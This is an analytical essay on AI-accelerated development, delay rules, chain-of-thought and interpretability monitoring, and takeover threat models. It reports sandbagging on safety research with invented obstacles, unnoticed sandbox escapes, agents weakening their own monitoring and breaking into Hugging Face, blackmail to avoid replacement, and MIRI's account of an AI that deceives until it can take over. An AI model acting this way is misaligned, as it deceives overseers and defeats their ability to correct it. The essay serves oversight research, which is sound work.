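Researchers understand A when B is half built, so they have three months to correct anything A has done wrong. They understand B on the day C is ready. By the time they understand C, D has existed for six weeks and has been helping to build E. If the gap between systems stays at six weeks, E is finished that same day. If the researchers then discover that C had been leaving flaws in its work, they would have to suspect D and E as well.

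Dividing the study time by the gap between models gives the number of newer models that exist when the study ends. Here it rises from a half, meaning the next model is unfinished, to one and then to two. It rises because the gap shrinks, even though the models are no harder to understand and the researchers are no worse at their jobs. Hiring more people would let the company study several models at once, but wouldn't shorten a study in which each experiment depends on the one before.

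The invented gaps are close to real ones. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At least one of them, and probably two, finished training during METR's eleven-week assessment. The dates don't show how much each model helped with the next, or how well Anthropic's staff understood that help.

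This can happen without full automation. METR (2026) made a similar point in May, when it criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that progress could accelerate substantially before AI did all the research. Each doubling of speed halves the gap, and the example requires only two halvings.

### What might limit the speed-up

If each gap between models were half the one before, the gaps would be 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on. These add up to 12 months, so infinitely many models would arrive within a year. That is impossible, so something has to stop the halving. Sceptics have suggested several things that could.

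The time that experiments take can limit how much faster a cleverer AI makes progress. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an agent that tests ideas one at a time. With probability β it picks a good idea through insight. Otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the ideas are good. Its chance of picking a good idea is β + (1 − β)r. If one idea in ten is good, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the cleverer agent finds good ideas 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas get rarer, its advantage grows toward a limit of 0.9/0.1, or ninefold.

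Each test also takes the same time however intelligent the researcher is. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

This argument is strongest for drugs and machines, and Luuk accepts that it is weaker for fully digital work, which includes most AI research. It also assumes that intelligence helps only in choosing which tests to run. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its model made the code run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer model made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as real savings in training, but they are some evidence that a capable AI can also make some of the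 tests faster.

Computing power is another possible limit, because companies need chips and electricity to run experiments and train models, and factories and power grids grow slowly. A third may be open-ended judgement, such as a sense of which problems matter. Anthropic concedes that larger models and more data might not produce this sense and that it might take a new idea, but argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, and its view changed several times during the assessment.

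People fall behind in understanding AI systems as soon as the gap between one system and its successor is shorter than the time it takes to study one. The sceptics are surely right that the gaps can't shrink forever, but a limit that takes effect after five halvings would come too late to help.

### A waiting period

Amodei's remedy is a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable, except for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He has also outlined a law for Congress that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days and let a qualified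 agency extend the wait.

Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model has to wait before helping with the next, the loop can't run faster than the wait allows, however quick the AI becomes. A 14-day wait permits at most 26 cycles a year, a 60-day wait 6, and a 90-day wait 4. In the example above, only the 90-day wait gives researchers time to understand C before it starts work on D. Luuk's simulations also suggest that fixed delays slow highly capable agents the most. When some steps required authorisation, such an agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold in the digital setting.

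A company could wait a fortnight with the model idle, learn nothing and carry on. Safety experts cited in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* argue that Amodei's proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and a wait that simply runs out is open to that criticism. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than its length, provided the agency asks what the company has learned. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei offers no safeguard against the officials who would hold such powers.

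The exemption for safety research also causes problems. Safety researchers have good reason to want the newest model first, but an unstudied model could then help write the tests that it and its successor must pass, where an untrustworthy model would do great harm. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better makes it both safer and more useful, and Anthropic currently decides for itself which work qualifies.

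Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days, recording which jobs used the new model or publishing the record. Outsiders could do some of this. Six METR researchers have had access similar to that of employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, though thezvi doubts that evaluators get all the access an employee has. A check on the exemption would need to cover how computing is split between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to examine that split in its assessment, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

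The waiting period also doesn't cover everything a new model might do. It would still allow training and testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during those stages.

### Before and after full automation

People still decide how much of the work to delegate and when to start the next training run. At this stage, C is mostly delay. Anthropic can clearly accept a 14-day delay, because it just put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks. So a company that lets a model work on its successor without first studying that model is unwilling to keep control, at least if the study would take a few weeks.

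Waiting ninety days with every model is harder for a company that does it alone. If its rivals finish a model every six weeks, they complete two during each wait. That may be why Anthropic has set itself a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants the law to require. The frontier companies could all wait ninety days much more easily together, as long as each could check that the others were waiting too, so here too the industry and the state seem more unwilling than unable to adopt the longer wait.

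After full automation, the time needed to understand a model might grow beyond three months. Nobody at the company would have made the design decisions or remember the reasons for them. Staff would have to ask AI systems to explain, which led to errors when the investigators at OpenAI did it. If successive models took three, six and then twelve months to understand, any fixed waiting period would eventually be too short. Anthropic describes a future in which today's occasional misalignment builds up from one model to the next, becoming more common and harder to explain, until people lose control.

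By then the company would no longer understand the process, but it might still be able to correct it. It could halt the process and go back to the last model that people had understood. C would be everything gained since that model. The company could probably bear that loss after two models, but perhaps not after twenty, when its customers and its own security depend on the newest one. Any company that plans to fully automate its research should therefore keep an older, well-understood model in working order and practise running the business on it.

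## Whether developers can still read and monitor their models

A waiting period of 14 or 90 days helps only if researchers can use it to find out what a model does and why. Besides the model's actions, they have two main windows into it. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. The other is its internal activity, the huge set of numbers it computes on the way to each word. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release.)

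Agents produce far more text than people can read, so developers typically have one AI model check another's actions and reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

### Why written reasoning helps, and why it can be incomplete

A language model usually produces text one token at a time and runs a fixed number of computing steps, called layers, for each token. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A pupil who can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their head has to use paper, which the teacher can then read. Similarly, a model that carries out a complicated plan usually has to put some of it into words. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring these words can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

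A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. The model can leave out any step it can work out internally, just as a pupil can answer 7 × 8 without writing down any working. Developers can also make the written reasoning less reliable by training on it. If they penalise a model for writing that it is going to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing that down.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes a real example of missing reasoning that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. Researchers caught the problem by noticing bad work: when the model worked on AI safety, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour. When the researchers then gave the model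 matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist if they described the work as improving AI's capabilities, and about 10% if they described it as safety research. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence of strategy, and that the model may treat such tasks as dubious without openly refusing them.

A model's internal activity contains the whole computation, but researchers need tools to translate it. One tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in the activity at a given layer would affect the model's output, and uses this to identify the concepts present there. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands may answer "yen" without writing "Japan", but the lens might find "Japan" in a middle layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that filters out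 noisy data and finds such intermediate steps more reliably, though they ask readers to treat this as a preliminary result.

### The warning of 2025

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations described readable reasoning as a unique opportunity for AI safety but warned that it might be fragile (Korbak et al., 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They advised developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The paper, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote, also asked developers to report how monitorable their models were, as Constantin (2026) recalls in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

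OpenAI has started measuring how well its models can be monitored, using a set of tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues built in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one kind of test, researchers change something about a task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected the answer. The basic score is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI released most of the test data in April 2026, so other developers can use it (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

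Early in 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at changing their written reasoning on request, and that they got worse with more training after pretraining and more time to think. This was encouraging because it suggested that models would also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor. AISI was less optimistic in May. Its report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 interviews with experts and described how oversight could erode.

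### What the tests show

In December AISI published its own measurements. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives AISI's main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), and Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's figures for control over written reasoning.

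| Measurement | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maths problems a model can solve without written working, by the time a strong competition student would need | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| How often a model changes its written reasoning as instructed | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Share of attempts to leave a weak simulated sandbox that succeed without alerting a monitor that sees only actions | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a newer model that AISI doesn't identify) |

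The 40-minute figure measures how hard the problems are, not how long the model takes. An independent estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, covered more kinds of task and gave a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. This range is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test set. Using data up to April 2026, the same forecasters had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

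OpenAI's figures for how well models control their reasoning come from more than 13,000 tasks and apply to reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens. AISI found a similar trend when it asked models to leave certain content out, but even recent models had trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. This difficulty is reassuring because the most dangerous plans probably need long reasoning.

The 45% figure comes from a test in which AISI told the model to try to escape and used a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards. The model still refused in 64% of runs, which AISI left out of the calculation. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI has no figures for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use, when nobody has asked them to.

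Models also increasingly recognise tests. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Uuk and colleagues had rated situational awareness, which includes recognising tests, "weakly implausible", but newer models have made that rating outdated. However, a model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that reason most about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests still helped show which models behaved better.

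Good test results also become harder to interpret as models become less readable. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80% of cases, giving 80 alerts. If the new model sets off 40 alerts, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. Developers can't tell which from the number of alerts alone, so they also need to test the monitor on misbehaviour they already know about.

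Monitors that read models' reasoning still work in many cases. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning remained transparent as they did so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also discussed their plans openly. The evidence that these monitors are becoming less effective is strong in tests that push models to hide something, but much weaker for everyday work, where Astra's poor effort on safety research is one of the few documented examples.

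### What developers choose and what they can't help

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied what makes the written reasoning of models at OpenAI easier or harder to monitor. They measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model can reason without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some changes to architecture made models better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give them more control over their writing. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

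This partly reverses OpenAI's finding earlier in the year that more training after pretraining seemed to reduce models' control over their reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the measures are imperfect. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, some tests found that models with more of this control were no better at evading monitors.

Better pretraining is the cause developers can do least about. A model that predicts text better can apparently also do more of its reasoning internally, so a developer that wants better predictions may have to accept that ability too.

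A model's architecture is more clearly the developer's choice. Mint's *Caution* says that Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", in which a model runs some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. The model can then take more steps without writing them out, which saves money. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* reports that OpenAI disputes a similar account in The Information. OpenAI says that Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company didn't intend this.

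OpenAI may not have intended the decline in monitorability, but it knew about it by the time it released the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability and, as quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, admits that the standard tests found a decrease. Three days after the date on the system card, Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI had measured the decline and could have avoided it by holding back the model, so it chose to accept it.

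Developers sometimes give up readable reasoning to save money. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power overall. For tasks the smaller model can do, C, the cost of keeping control, is that extra computing. OpenAI already spends heavily on monitoring, so it can evidently afford some of the extra computing. A developer that uses the larger model for these tasks only because it is cheaper is unwilling to pay for control.

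The smaller model can't help with tasks that only the largest models can do. For those tasks, C is the value of going without the stronger model until someone finds another way to monitor it. Like any long pause, this would be easier for the leading companies to bear together than for one to bear alone, so better pretraining leaves a single company with less choice than the industry as a whole.

### Reading the inside of a model

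If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will need interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Anthropic's interpretability team has spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. In December 2026 the team announced that it had shifted its focus to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

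Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. It wants them partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, as Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also needs the tools to investigate incidents, where the explanation often depends on what the model was computing when it acted.

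Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help make powerful AI safe. Since two of the best-known teams in the field independently scaled back the same goal, it is probably hard for reasons other than one company's budget.

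MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about powerful AI, argues in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* that developers grow their models by automated training instead of designing them, so they can only patch faults by trial and error. One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks while under instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Musk said that changing Grok's instructions had not worked and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model.

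MIRI is right that developers rarely understand the root of such faults, but control doesn't always require that understanding. OpenAI removed GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an older version, before anyone had fully explained the cause. That worked because anyone who used the chatbot could see the fault. Internal monitors matter most for hidden faults, where it is also hardest to check whether a monitor works. An internal readout may indicate that a model is planning to deceive someone, but researchers seldom have an independent record of the model's plans to compare it with.

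### Low risk because the models are limited

Anthropic judged in its risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR assessed that claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming the low risk.

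METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic concedes part of this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company wrote that its models may understand more about how it tests and monitors them than its researchers believe.

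There may be no catastrophe because the model can't cause one, because it has no tendency to, or because people would stop it in time. Only the last reason shows that the control loop works. A developer whose model is too weak to do great damage would have got through July safely even with poor monitors.

The low risk in July is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic was doing enough to keep control. Its monitors may have been good enough, or it may have done too little and been lucky that its models were limited. The protection from those limits also disappears as the models improve, and Anthropic is working to improve them. METR's judgement was about July's models, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since, so each new model needs a new argument that the risk is low. Each argument will have to depend more on monitoring than the last, while reading a model's reasoning becomes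 a less reliable way to monitor it.

### Monitorability as a condition for stronger models

OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to set a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before taking AI past each threshold, and the criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability.

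To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text that it hasn't seen before. For each token, they calculate −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average over all tokens is the log-perplexity, and e raised to that average is the perplexity. Perfect prediction gives a log-perplexity of 0. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft followed OpenAI and published a figure of 0.819 for one of its models. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.27, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.27 equally likely tokens. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.14.

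Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because the result depends on how each one divides text into tokens. Microsoft's figure is comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same tokens and test text. Perplexity also measures only pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable, so a limit on perplexity would not have restricted that progress.

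This last weakness matters less for monitorability than it seems. Much of the progress in those years came from training models to reason at length in writing, which monitors could read. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, and Wang and colleagues link better pretraining to reasoning that models do without writing it down. Perplexity may therefore be a fair warning sign of progress that makes models harder to read, even if it measures overall progress poorly.

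A bigger gap is that the proposal doesn't say how monitorable a model must be. OpenAI paused training in September to work on safety and security. But in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra after finding that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A useful rule would set a minimum monitoring score before training begins, require tests on misbehaviour that is new to the monitor, and state what happens if the model fails. It should also give developers credit for other ways of catching misbehaviour. Otherwise they would have a reason to make the written reasoning look good, and training for that could make it less honest.

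Such a rule would also encourage companies to invest in the other remedies. At present, a company that uses more computing to keep its model's reasoning readable gives its rivals an advantage. If no company could go past a threshold without effective monitoring, readable reasoning and interpretability would help companies move ahead. Shared standards would matter most for architecture, because a company that is alone in giving up a cheaper design loses money for as long as its rivals use it.

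### When nobody paid for the capacity in time

Spending more money doesn't always let developers learn to read their models sooner. Suppose a reliable way to read a model's internal activity takes four years to develop, and hiring more researchers doesn't make it faster. The first model that needs it will be ready in one year. A developer that starts the research now has to delay the model by three years. If it had started three years ago, it would have had to pay for the research but not delay the model.

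C was once only the price of a research programme, but it now also includes a three-year delay, which is probably more than a single company can bear. The company's capacity is now exhausted, but it was unwilling to pay when C was lower. Calling the case only "exhausted capacity" would reward the company for neglecting research, since spending less early on would give it a better excuse later. A fair verdict should include both the present date and the last date on which the company could still have acted.

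Research can fail, and a company that skips a hopeless project loses no control by doing so. A lack of funding therefore counts as unwillingness only if there was good reason to think the money would have helped. There was good reason in the case of readable reasoning, because it existed in 2025, experts from the leading companies had warned in writing that it was fragile, and Guan and colleagues later identified one way to get more of it by spending more. Where developers have since given it up to save money or computing, they were unwilling to keep it.

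The argument that developers have reached the limit of their abilities is stronger when it comes to fully understanding their models, because capable teams have tried for years and found it too difficult. But their companies may have been able to fund more of this work. In the autumn, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), so it evidently had people to spare for safety when it decided that safety was urgent. Nobody outside the companies can say how much more they could have spent on understanding their models.

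## Takeover by an AI far more capable than its overseers

In July 2026, METR thought Anthropic's models posed a low risk, mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In the best-known account of losing control, by contrast, a company builds a misaligned AI far more capable than people. The AI behaves well until nobody can correct it, then takes over. Writers on the subject call such an AI a superintelligence, meaning that it substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science, business and war.

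People usually explain this threat model by exhausted capacity, since overseers so far behind could neither understand the system nor stop it.

### How a takeover would work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the problem at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter essay that both men reviewed, argues roughly as follows:

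1. Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, so they train it to keep pursuing a goal whatever gets in the way.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and developers can't choose or inspect the goal that produces the behaviour. The AI may end up with a goal that only matched the intended one during training. Similarly, a taste for sweet food once led people to a good diet and now leads them to junk food.
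3. Whatever its goal, the AI will achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gains resources. People who might retrain it or switch it off are obstacles.
4. A capable AI can work this out, so it acts as people want until it is strong enough to win.
5. It then wins, because it thinks faster and invents better technology. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and so do about 200 years of thinking every week.

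Developers normally improve AI by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. The fourth step makes that impossible, because the first failure they saw would be the takeover. Tests wouldn't help much either. MIRI compares them to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

Some evidence supports the third and fourth steps. MIRI cites Apollo Research's finding that Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-spreading programs and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. In another experiment, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. But the researchers caught these models, so the results show a tendency to misbehave but not much skill at hiding it. A model that hid perfectly would leave no evidence, which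 is worrying but also makes the fourth step hard to refute, because good behavior is as consistent with it as bad behavior.

Luuk doubts that the fifth step would be fast. For a catastrophe to follow quickly, the AI must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it fast, then use it to gain control of something dangerous. If it needs new physical inventions, it has to wait for experiments. The quick routes are purely digital or rely on something catastrophic that people have already built and protected badly. MIRI replies that a fast-thinking AI would plan each experiment carefully and prefer tiny machines or microbes, which are quicker to test. Luuk's argument is reassuring only if people would notice the preparations, because an AI that is good at hiding can wait.

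### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build, at an affordable price, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power would help it | Ability to build |
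| 2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | The decision to build and deploy |
| 3. AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to deploy | Ability to align, though the word "attractive" brings in the decision |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | Both, since somebody deployed them and nobody prevented the damage |
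| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Ability to correct |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | A judgement of value |

Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises hold at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Much of this gap can come from modest disagreements about each premise. If each premise had a probability of 61%, the probability of all six would be about 5%. To reach 90%, each would need a probability of over 98%. MIRI thinks such confidence is reasonable because many paths seem to lead to extinction.

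Halving the probability of any one premise halves the overall probability. Halving the chance that people deploy such a system would therefore help as much as halving the chance that they fail to survive it. Premise 5 is the clearest case of creators no longer being able to use their control, but it matters only if somebody has already made the choices in premises 2 and 4.

Carlsmith also argues that an AI takeover would differ from other technological accidents, such as nuclear contamination, because the AI could try to spread and to outwit the people containing it. He is more cautious about the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. Unlike chimpanzees, who had no influence over how humans evolved, people can shape the AI they build. Premise 3 addresses how much that ability helps.

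### Can a program check for harm?

Some writers believe that nobody could contain a superintelligence, even in principle. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) base their argument on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

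Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Suppose somebody has written Harm, a program that examines any program and its input and always correctly reports whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T only calculates, so it is harmless. Now write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, once T stops, does something that harms people.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful part.
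4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. A "yes" means that T stops, and a "no" means that it runs forever.
5. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. No program can do that, so Harm can't exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence can run any program a computer can run and that its input is as complex as the world. Perfect containment would mean stopping it whenever it is going to do harm and letting it run otherwise. This requires Harm, a procedure that determines whether a program will do harm.

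The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that gives a correct answer for every possible program. Developers can choose which programs to run, so they could use a cautious checker that sometimes returns "can't tell", and run only the programs it clears. The proof allows such a checker, though it would reject some harmless programs.

The paper's own example, the busy beaver, supports this reply but also shows its limits. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, out of all programs of a given size for a very simple computer. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 mathematicians still hadn't settled the behaviour of about 40 programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the rest with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore solve part of a problem that has no general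 solution, but this part took decades, and the programs were tiny compared with an AI model.

Alfonseca and colleagues address the proposal to build only restricted programs. They answer that formal verification, which proves that a program has the properties its makers want, works only for narrow uses such as train scheduling, and that an AI meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be so restricted. They may be right, but this part of their argument is a claim about what people want from AI rather than a theorem. Humanity has always lived without a superintelligence, so it could evidently continue to do so.

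Nobody can formally verify today's models either, so a strict rule against unverified programs would also ban ChatGPT. People run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and they keep control by noticing faults and correcting them in time. The proof doesn't rule out controlling a superintelligence the same way. The danger comes from deception, which is step 4 of MIRI's argument.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, but argues that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence completely safe, and that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He complains that researchers assume the problem has a solution without having shown that it does. He quotes Yudkowsky's warning that "impossible" can mean either that someone has a proof or that someone can't see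 a way. A claim that no safe design exists covers every possible design, so one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that a solution exists but nobody will get around to finding it in time. If so, people would lose control at least partly through unwillingness.

### Six disturbances and two responses

A second argument that overseers may be unable to control an AI comes from the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, stated in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a system can disturb its overseer in six ways and the overseer has two responses, A and B. Each pairing of a disturbance with a response leads to one of six outcomes.

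| Disturbance | Outcome of response A | Outcome of response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |

No outcome appears twice in the same column, so the overseer can produce any one outcome for at most two disturbances. Six disturbances therefore lead to at least 6/2 = 3 different outcomes, whatever the overseer chooses. It can achieve this minimum by answering A to disturbances 1, 3 and 5 and B to the rest, which gives a, c and e. If only a is acceptable, the overseer fails in four cases out of six. The corresponding worry about AI is that a superintelligence could do far more things than people have answers for.

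People can improve the ratio by changing either number. With three suitable responses, the minimum falls to two outcomes. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a second AI that could add responses by watching a conversation and privately warning the user when the first AI may be manipulating them. It can't block messages, so the user still has to act on the warning.

Alternatively, people can restrict the system. If it can cause only two of the six disturbances, two responses may be enough. Luuk prefers this approach. He defines control as the actions open to an AI, and represents the AI's effect on the world as the sum of three terms: intelligence × knowledge × control, knowledge × control, and control alone. If intelligence is 1, knowledge 0.5 and control 0.4, the sum is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8. Halving intelligence reduces it only to 0.7, while halving control reduces it to 0.4, because control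 is part of every term.

The formula treats the three quantities as separate, but a more intelligent system may be better at getting around restrictions. OpenAI's agents, for example, used their shared software store to get onto the internet. Luuk counts such a break-in as a gain in control and accepts that restrictions are weaker in purely digital settings. MIRI adds that a system buried underground with no connections would be safe but useless, and companies build AI because they want it to affect the world.

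Ashby's law also assumes that the same response produces a different outcome for each disturbance. An off switch that always works breaks this assumption, because its column would contain "off" six times. That one response would deal with all six disturbances, or any larger number. The law therefore doesn't rule out people controlling something more complicated than themselves. It becomes a serious problem if the AI can disable the simple responses or hide the need for them, and the takeover model includes both. The overseers also wouldn't know how many disturbances to prepare for.

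### Games between overseers and stronger models

Experiments can partly determine how often a weaker overseer loses to a stronger system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests this with four games played between language models. A "Guard" tries to keep control, and a "Houdini" tries to evade it.

The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the Houdini's rating in a game is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)). That is 50% at equal ratings and about 9% at a gap of 400 points. Each model had a general rating, taken from a public website where people compare chatbots, and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. The researchers then estimated how much a higher general rating improves each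 side's play.

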